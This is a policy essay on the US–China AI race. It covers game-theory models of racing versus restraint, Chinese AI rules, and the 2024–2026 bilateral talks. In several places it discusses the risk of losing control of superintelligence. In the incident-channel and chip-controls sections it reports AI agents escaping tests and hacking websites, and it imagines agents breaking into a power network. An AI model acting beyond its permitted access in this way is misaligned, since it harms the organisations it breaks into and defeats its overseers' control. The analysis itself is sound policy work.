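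A broader law may follow. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation to supervise AI across its whole life cycle, including data and computing power. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The law could bring training under supervision. But Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report on the briefing, says the provisions on data, computing power and algorithms are meant to support them, so the law might subsidise computing power without ever capping it.

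Beijing's hard line on imports of Nvidia chips is the policy that most clearly holds back Chinese AI training, because it deprives the country's developers of compute. Trivium China, a research firm, sees this policy, tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases as parts of a wider choice to put long-term development and stability ahead of reaching the frontier quickly. Beijing wants self-sufficiency in chips, and fear of advanced AI seems to have little to do with the policy. But it is evidence that China's leaders will accept slower frontier progress for a goal they value more.

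### What this means for American rules

Carr (2026) objects in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* that Amodei's plan treats China as the difficult last participant in a system the United States and its allies must create first, although China already has an extensive system of its own. By her account, American regulation would not burden only one side. Chinese companies have come within about four to eight months of the American frontier despite pre-release assessments. This is evidence that such checks do not necessarily cripple a developer, although distillation helped these companies, and they might have come closer without the checks.

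Others think that China regulates for political control and would never let safety slow its frontier AI development. The tests' focus on political content supports this, since a company that teaches its chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects gives up very little capability in coding or research. The exemption for internal use supports it too. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable through standards and state oversight, a view that gives them little reason to stop training. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed when version 2.0 of the framework came out that the CAC had not rushed to follow its generative AI rules with new binding ones.

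Carr is right about rules on public release, where China requires more of developers than California does. Requiring American companies to publish safety policies or test models before release would therefore not impose a burden that Chinese companies escape, although the American tests would probably cover different dangers and might take longer. The sceptics are right about training, because China currently has no counterpart to an American cap on compute or a pause.

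## Whether racing is each side's best choice

Premise 4 is that being overtaken by China is worse than the harms a rule would prevent. Defenders of the China objection often add that restraint would be irrational, because the United States does better by racing no matter what China does. Premise 4 alone does not support this further claim. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show what else the claim needs.

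### Two games with the same moves

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain frontier development or to race. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a country. The payoffs below are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. Each cell lists the American payoff first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
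| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that this model fits. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had restrained. Suppose the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining if China restrains, and 1 by racing and 0 by restraining if China races. If China faces the same payoffs, both race and get 1, when they could each have had 3.

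The example can also include an AI catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 10, whoever causes it. Its assumed probability is zero if both restrain, 15% if one races and 20% if both do. Each country's expected payoff therefore falls by 1.5 when one races and by 2 when both do.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| US races | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

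The United States still does better by racing if China races, but it now does better by holding back if China holds back. This is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Whether both countries are racing or both are holding back, neither would want to change course alone, so either outcome can last.

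The best US choice depends on the probability *q* that China restrains itself. Restraint is worth 3*q* − 1.5(1 − *q*) to the United States, and racing is worth 2.5*q* − (1 − *q*). The two are equal at *q* = ½, so restraint is better if China is more likely to restrain itself than to race.

The result depends mainly on how much danger the first country to race creates. Racing alone gains a country 1 (4 instead of 3), so it is worse than joint restraint once the expected loss it adds is more than 1. At a 15% risk, that happens when the loss from a catastrophe is more than about 6.7. If the loss is smaller, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 20, restraint is better even against a rival that races, because joining the race adds five percentage points of risk, and the expected loss from that is greater than the gain of 1.

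Premise 4 holds in both tables, since the United States would rather race alongside China than restrain alone. This is a good argument against unilateral restraint, but it counts against conditional restraint only if the danger is too small to turn the first game into the second.

Each government also acts on its own estimate of the danger. If Beijing thought that one country racing carried a risk of only 5%, it would expect a payoff of 3.5 from racing alone and would race. Washington would then do better to race as well, even if it believed the risk was 15%. So one sceptical government can prevent joint restraint, and that government could be Washington, since Trump has called an AI takeover a hoax.

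### How quickly each side must notice cheating

Countries can change course later, and this can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they play the first game repeatedly, and each restrains until it catches the other racing, then races for good. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A country that cheats unnoticed for *k* periods gets 4 in each of them and 1 in every period afterwards, while a country that keeps restraining gets 3 throughout. Restraint is at least as good when

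3 ≥ 4(1 − δ*ᵏ*) + δ*ᵏ*, which simplifies to δ*ᵏ* ≥ 1/3.

With a discount factor of 0.9, each side must notice cheating within 10 periods, so detection doesn't have to be instant. Whether inspectors or satellites could detect cheating that quickly is a technical question.

This reasoning fails if cheating can produce an irreversible lead, because the threat of a future race won't deter a side that expects to have won by then. If a cheater needs only six periods to get permanently ahead, the other side must notice within six, however patient both governments are. Even a chance that the contest will end suddenly shortens the time allowed for detection. If that chance is 20% in each period, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the time allowed falls from 10 periods to three.

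In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they are slow to find out, it is possible that neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stops first cannot count on its rival to follow in time. The same is true however quickly they find out if each firm thinks its rival is probably a fanatic who will never stop.

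Faster detection does not always help, though. At moderate levels of trust, it can give each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, which can ruin an agreement to stop early. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

In a later model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, as a fraction of the fastest possible AI progress, and disaster becomes possible only when AI gets ahead of it. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest version, the danger beyond the safe level is a constant rate λ, and there are three cases:

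| Danger | What can last without a treaty |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not a permanent joint slowdown |
| λ between the two limits | Either |
| λ above (1 − *g*)*α* | A joint slowdown, but not all-out racing |

These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. If firms can hide new models for a while, a joint slowdown in the middle case can last only if the delay in detection stays below some maximum. If the danger is below the lower limit, even immediate detection can't sustain a joint slowdown. If the danger is above the upper limit, a joint slowdown can last however long the delay, although a race can also last in that case.

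In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes a slowdown easier to sustain because firms then gain less by racing ahead of that research. Governments could therefore usefully speed up safety research before they trust each other. But the firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Why a close race can be less safe

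The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A number *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as the disaster.

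When the teams know one another's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety. This resembles Amodei's limit on slowing down, since a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. In the model, though, the same lead allows more caution when the teams are less hostile, because *e* is lower.

In the model, more information about skill can also raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any team's skill, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own skill, and to 42% if each knows both teams' skill. A team that doesn't know any team's skill chooses one safety level for all situations and gains little from lowering it slightly, while a leader who knows that a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut safety. However, when skill matters little and enmity is low, sharing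 all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own skill.

This is not a reason for China and the United States to avoid inspecting each other. Armstrong and colleagues studied knowledge of how capable a rival is, while the detection condition concerns whether a rival has kept its word. An inspection that confirmed a halt in training but revealed little about the quality of a country's models would provide the useful knowledge with little of the harmful kind. Each side can already tell roughly how capable the other is from public benchmarks.

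In the model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no information, the risk rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. The United States has five main frontier developers. A law that held them all to the same precautions would stop them from competing with one another by cutting safety, even if it didn't cover Chinese developers. The model doesn't include such a law, but its logic suggests that the law could lower the risk without an agreement with Beijing.

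### Whether a shared danger restrains anyone

Several recent models show the same switch as the worked example, from a prisoner's dilemma to a game in which mutual restraint is stable. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risk of accelerating, both tend to accelerate. If the risk outweighs the benefit, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still accelerate. The model assumes that one country will develop AGI, so this result supports careful development more directly than it supports a ban. Root (2026), also at RAND, found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General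 Intelligence* that risks accumulating over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the danger must be for countries to pause rather than race. In its model, each country either pauses to make its AI safe or races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. *C* is the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6. A country would pause while its rival raced only if *C* exceeded about 8.9. Between those values, both countries prefer a mutual pause, but each needs to trust the other to pause too.

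The thresholds change when one country leads. A country that is very far ahead would pause at any *C*, because it expects to win anyway. The country behind would join the pause only if *C* exceeded about 4.2, since racing offers its only real chance of winning. In this model, a larger American lead makes the United States more willing to pause and China less willing, which counts against Anthropic's claim that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. However, the model treats the contest as a single choice and leaves out bargaining, in which the leader could offer something in return for a pause, such as relief from chip controls.

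Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by taking the case for racing at its word. That case assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other military, and that governments understand this. If so, they argue, a race exposes its participants to three dangers:

- A rival might attack before it loses the ability to defend itself.
- An AI strong enough to defeat a great power would also be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it.
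- The few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

Each country should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should want to build it only if it expects the other to.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear can still start a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would then build superintelligence. An agreement that reduced China's chance of building it to below 10% would reverse that decision, which is why they think imperfect verification would be enough. Their argument assumes that both governments are rational and well informed.

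The strongest dissent comes from Tan (2025), who argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous shared danger would not restrain either country. In his model, the race is under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster hurts both countries equally. Because a country would suffer the same harm whether it led or followed, that harm does not affect its decision to go first.

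A small change to the worked example produces this effect. Suppose China is racing, and the risk is 20% whether or not the United States races too. The United States gets −2 by restraining and −1 by racing. Racing is better by 1, as it was without a catastrophe, and would still be better by 1 if the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for such cases, in which countries deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

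The cancellation depends on the rival racing whatever happens and on one's own restraint not lowering the risk. Tan says that RAND's cooperative result applies to the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival accelerates by default. The United States and China are already competing, but either could still slow down if it saw the other doing so. Fudenberg and Koh modeled players who can stop in the middle of a race, and found that quick detection and enough trust made stopping possible. Tan's result is therefore a serious warning about a race that neither side can observe or interrupt, but it applies less strongly to the present competition.

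He also doubts that a smaller AI disaster would persuade countries to stop racing, because the prize for winning would remain. Amodei, by contrast, thought compelling evidence of danger could make a treaty possible. In the worked example, such evidence could raise a government's estimate of the risk from 5% to 15%. That would turn its prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but the government would still need a reason to think the other side would hold back too.

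Tan proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. Suppose that, in the first table, a country that raced alone had to give 1.5 of its 4 to the other. It would keep 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and the country that showed restraint would get 1.5, more than the 1 from a mutual race. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, even with no risk of catastrophe. Sharing would be difficult to enforce, however, because a country that had won a decisive advantage could refuse to share.

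### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that countries can restrain each other without trust. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, they expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, with anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position. They also want countries to strengthen their economies and militaries with AI and to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

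The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If a sabotaged country gets 0 in the first table, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds one in four, even without counting the damage from retaliation. Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat as one of the main dangers of a race, because a country might wrongly believe it could keep a strike limited. They add that secrecy would not remove the danger, since a rival that can spy on an American project can copy the results, and one that cannot has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

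Sabotage also depends on a country noticing a dangerous project before it succeeds and distinguishing it from ordinary commercial training. Otherwise, the country may attack too late or attack the wrong target.

### How bad a Chinese lead would be

The answer determines how much the United States would lose if it alone held back. Anthropic argues in detail that the loss would be very large. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. China's military is already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese company had been first to develop a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks, Beijing could have used it to get further into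 American infrastructure.

These are good reasons to prefer an American lead, but they do not show that a Chinese lead of a few months would be as bad as a catastrophe that affects everyone. Bauschard doubts that a slight advantage in models would easily become military domination, and that doubt applies here too. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage from 100% to 70% halves the danger needed for a stable pause between evenly matched countries, from a *C* of about 1.6 to 0.8. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

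China also has reason to fear losing the race. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who takes this seriously would see holding back while the US races as a threat to the Party's survival, much as Bessent sees danger in the US holding back while China races. But if Beijing cares mainly about putting AI to use, it loses less by coming second in developing the most advanced models.

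### How likely loss of control is

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, while typical estimates for extinction alone are around 5%. These are opinions about systems that nobody has built, so 15% is a reasonable assumption to try in a model, but it isn't a measurement. Two of the seven researchers who wrote the paper also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely.

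Small differences in the estimated risk can change which game the two sides are playing. In the worked example, with a loss of 10, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of 10%. In a stag hunt, each side has reason to hold back if the other does. Someone who accepts the 5% figure therefore sees a different game from someone who accepts 15%, even if they agree on everything else. Someone who accepts 5% but puts the loss from extinction at 30 instead of 10 also faces a stag hunt.

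The more someone expects the winner to gain, the more danger they should also expect. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI could give one country a decisive military advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to respond. That speed would also leave developers little time to learn how to control it. Slower progress would make both losing control and losing the race less worrying. Politicians who say both that the winner will take everything and that the risks are manageable need a separate reason to think the risks are manageable.

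Governments act on the danger they perceive, so Roussel and colleagues look for signs that concern is growing. They cite open letters, polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and President Biden's executive order on AI that year. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The evidence of rising public concern comes mostly from American polls, and we can learn little from it about what Xi and his colleagues believe.

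### Whether there is a finish line

A finish line is a point after which the loser can never catch up. The models of Armstrong and colleagues, RAND, Roussel and Tan all assume something close to a finish line, because the contest in them ends when somebody builds the decisive system. A defender of racing quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* states the assumption this way: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

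Anthropic disagrees, though it wants the United States to stay ahead. It says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, and it expects a continuing contest over the quality, use and worldwide sale of AI. It also warns that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. If the contest continues, a country that discovers cheating can respond, and one that is delayed by a few months loses market share and some military advantage but not its independence.

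No advance so far appears to have decided the race, since the measured American lead is still only months. The best argument that this could change is based on automated research. Anthropic expects AI to do more of the work of building its successors, so that an advantage in compute leads to better methods and then to a durable lead. A country that automated research six months before its rival might never be caught, unless its methods leaked or further progress became much harder.

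Nobody knows yet which of these will happen. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy that does not depend on knowing. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. If such defences worked, the country that came second would lose less, and restraint would be less dangerous for both countries.

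## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

Premise 3 includes the claim that China would not restrain itself by agreement. American and Chinese officials have talked about AI since 2024, so there is a record to test this claim against. The steps in it fall into four levels of commitment:

1. **A shared statement.** Both governments endorse the same principle, but neither has to do anything.
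2. **A communication channel.** Officials agree to meet, or to contact each other in certain situations.
3. **A mutual norm.** Each government publicly accepts the same rule for its own conduct, without checks.
4. **A binding limit with checks.** Both accept a limit, and each can verify that the other keeps it.

Only the fourth would be conditional restraint, and the two governments have not reached it.

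| Date | Step | Level |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Channel, used once |
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons decisions | Mutual norm |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit | Shared statement, not specific to AI |
| September 2026 | First Bessent–He dialogue and Washington summit | Channel |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Shared statement, or a mutual norm if China confirms Bessent's account |

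### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side explained how its country handles those risks, but they issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

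Biden and Xi reached a more specific understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's official summary included the same point. This counts as a mutual norm because both governments put the same rule about their own conduct in writing.

The norm changed little for the United States, where keeping a human in control of nuclear decisions was already policy. It is also narrow, since AI can still analyse radar data and recommend a response as long as a person decides. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check how much that person relies on the software. The statement shows that Beijing will accept a written rule on AI in an area central to its security, but it did not require any developer in either country to slow down.

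### The talks resume

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which is too general to commit either country to anything on AI. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Xi's emphasis on stability as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The visit mattered to the AI talks mainly because it was the first of four meetings the two leaders planned for 2026.

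Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Officials had already met on AI in Geneva. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes AI as part of trade consultations.

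Bessent and He are more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and they already meet regularly. But under this arrangement, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks, and either side could try to trade a safety measure for soybeans or chips. Neither man's department builds or tests AI models, so others would have to do the technical work.

Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Two days before the summit, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg sees the proposal as an early sign that the administration's diplomacy did not match its public statements. The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but not to deals with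 Beijing. A notification system would also constrain the two countries little, since both could still build whatever they like.

### Two texts from the Washington summit

Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Hours later, on 24 September, Xi said beside him at the White House that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi's statement as showing some openness to setting boundaries. Xi did not name any, so his statement neither confirms nor clearly contradicts Trump's claim about China's position.

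The White House published the results late the next day, and China's Foreign Ministry published its own version. The two texts are the same in substance. The governments would set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term instead of "AI" (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). The Chinese ministry referred to the "China-US AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Four days after the American text appeared, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super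 intelligence" (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). Xinhua continued to write "AI" in its account of the November meeting.

The difference is harmless for now because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It could matter if a later agreement limited "SI". Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a government that wanted to avoid the limit could claim that its newest model fell far short of that level.

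Commentators disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) ranked the AI channel above the tariff truce extension in long-term importance.

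### How the incident channel might work

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into the network of a Chinese power company. This is realistic, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers, and officials in Beijing would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether it was an accident or the start of an attack.

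Washington could use a working channel to tell Beijing what had happened, which systems the agents had reached and when the company had shut them down. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that without such a channel, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". He called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

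A country that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so the message would need to include evidence the other side could check, such as technical logs or the addresses of the servers involved. The governments would also need to agree in advance on who answers, how quickly, and what must be reported. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted the same gap when the White House announced the channel. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on 19 November that the two sides still had to work out the details.

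A channel between the two governments would reduce the risk that an AI accident leads to a military crisis, which is a benefit whether or not the two countries are racing. Even a perfect channel would not slow frontier development.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the next meeting. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could be useful later, because two governments that measure hacking ability differently would struggle to agree on a limit to it.

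Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. There are three distinct accounts of what they said about AI.

In the first, according to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). He did not mention weapons or military decisions. He had said nearly the same thing in Washington.

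Bessent gave the second account on CNBC the next day. He said the two leaders agreed that people must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions". The agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. Its only public source is therefore an American official who described it as one of the trip's main achievements.

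Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference on 20 November but did not specify any. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the regulations would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026) reports both remarks in *Bessent* and adds that the White House did not reply to a request for comment on the agreement.

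On the day of the meeting, Trump had told the summit that he would not allow "globalist regulation" or anything else to "control or stifle" AI (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his approach with Xi's. Trump may have been rejecting global rules while accepting bilateral ones, but his description of China's position also changed. In September he said China wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and in November he said Xi wanted moderate regulation. Trump's statements are therefore poor evidence of what Beijing would accept. Xi's public position was vague but the same in both months.

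If Beijing confirmed Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding would be a broader norm than the 2024 statement because it would also cover conventional weapons. Its scope depends on the wording, and Bessent gave three versions in one interview. Suppose an officer launches a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets for several hours. That would break a rule that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. It might break a rule against AI acting autonomously in "major military actions", depending on the size of the swarm. It would satisfy Bessent's later version, that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

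Neither government has defined what counts as a major operation or explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. Humans would then be involved in every decision but control very few. The United States is also expanding its military AI, and in September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

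Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition. "We must stay ahead," he told CNBC about the race. The understanding is therefore no evidence that either country would slow its frontier developers.

### The dialogue round planned for November

Both September texts included a promise of another exchange in November. According to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan, the two governments had confirmed the exchange for November 27, again under the trade mechanism, and their teams had held several rounds of preparatory talks on the agenda and participants.

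It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Neither government is known to have published an account by early December, and no definition of an incident or exchange of testing methods has become public. Officials may have met quietly, or counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. If they postponed the round, the new dialogue would be following the pattern of the Geneva talks, which ended after one meeting.

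### First steps or empty ones

These may be the first steps toward broader agreement. Governments that distrust each other rarely begin with inspections, and officials who have agreed on what an incident is will find it easier to agree on more difficult issues. Amodei recommended a similar order to the UN Security Council on 23 September, starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's promises. The record since 2024 gives this view some support. The talks resumed under a new American president after a long gap, and Trump's administration proposed an incident channel while publicly opposing guardrails.

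The other interpretation is that the agreements don't require either country to give up or limit anything. No company has delayed a model because of them, and neither military has cancelled a weapon. Both leaders also benefit from the appearance of progress. Xi can present China as the responsible power, as Roytburg observes, and Trump can claim a diplomatic success without accepting a rule that American companies dislike. If CSIS is right about Beijing's aims in May, China also has a reason to keep talking without ever intending to slow down, because talks may delay the next round of export controls.

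Promises alone cannot show whether a country will hold back, as the game with a shared danger in the comparison of racing and restraint illustrates. In that game, both countries do best if they hold back together. But a country that planned to race would still want its rival to hold back, because it would then get 2.5 instead of −1, so it would make the same promises as a country that meant to keep them. Its rival could tell the difference only from actions that would hurt a country planning to cheat.

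The incident channel could help build trust between the two governments. A government that promptly reported an accident at one of its own companies would be admitting a failure and giving a rival technical details. If Beijing and Washington both did this several times, each would have more reason to believe the other on larger matters. Written Chinese confirmation of the Shenzhen understanding would be a weaker sign of good faith, since a promise that nobody can check is easy to put in writing.

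On frontier development, the evidence so far fits the second interpretation better. The channel is less than three months old, and nobody has publicly reported using it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks. But Chan said an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

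This supports part of premise 3. China has not agreed to restrain its frontier developers, and nothing in the talks suggests that it is about to. The rest of the premise, that China would not agree, can't be judged from the record because neither government has publicly proposed a limit on training for the other to accept or refuse. Trump has rejected rules more explicitly than Xi has, and someone in Beijing could use the same record to argue that the United States would never agree to restrain itself.

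### Chip controls and the Miami summit

Beijing raises American control of advanced chips more consistently than any other obstacle. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's top requests in Washington in September. At the UN Security Council that week, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Washington instead tightened the controls, releasing its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

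Bessent sees the controls as part of staying ahead, and he described Chinese models as dangerous because attackers use them. He exaggerated when he told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. His argument still explains why the administration is reluctant to trade chips for Chinese promises. If American models are the best defence against Chinese ones, as he claims, giving China more computing power would weaken that defence.

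A bargain would also have to offer China something it wants. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows them to buy, because China is trying to build its own. If so, permission to buy more H200s is worth little to Beijing, and the United States would probably have to offer better chips or chip-making tools, which it has been least willing to sell.

China can retaliate in kind. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States remain about 75% below their level before China restricted them, despite last year's trade deal. Benjamin Kostrzewa, a Hong Kong trade lawyer quoted in the report, thinks the new chip rule and the Nvidia scandal have made the truce more fragile. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief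 executive in November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Bessent said the scandal did not come up in the Shenzhen meeting, but it has strengthened demands in Congress for tighter controls.

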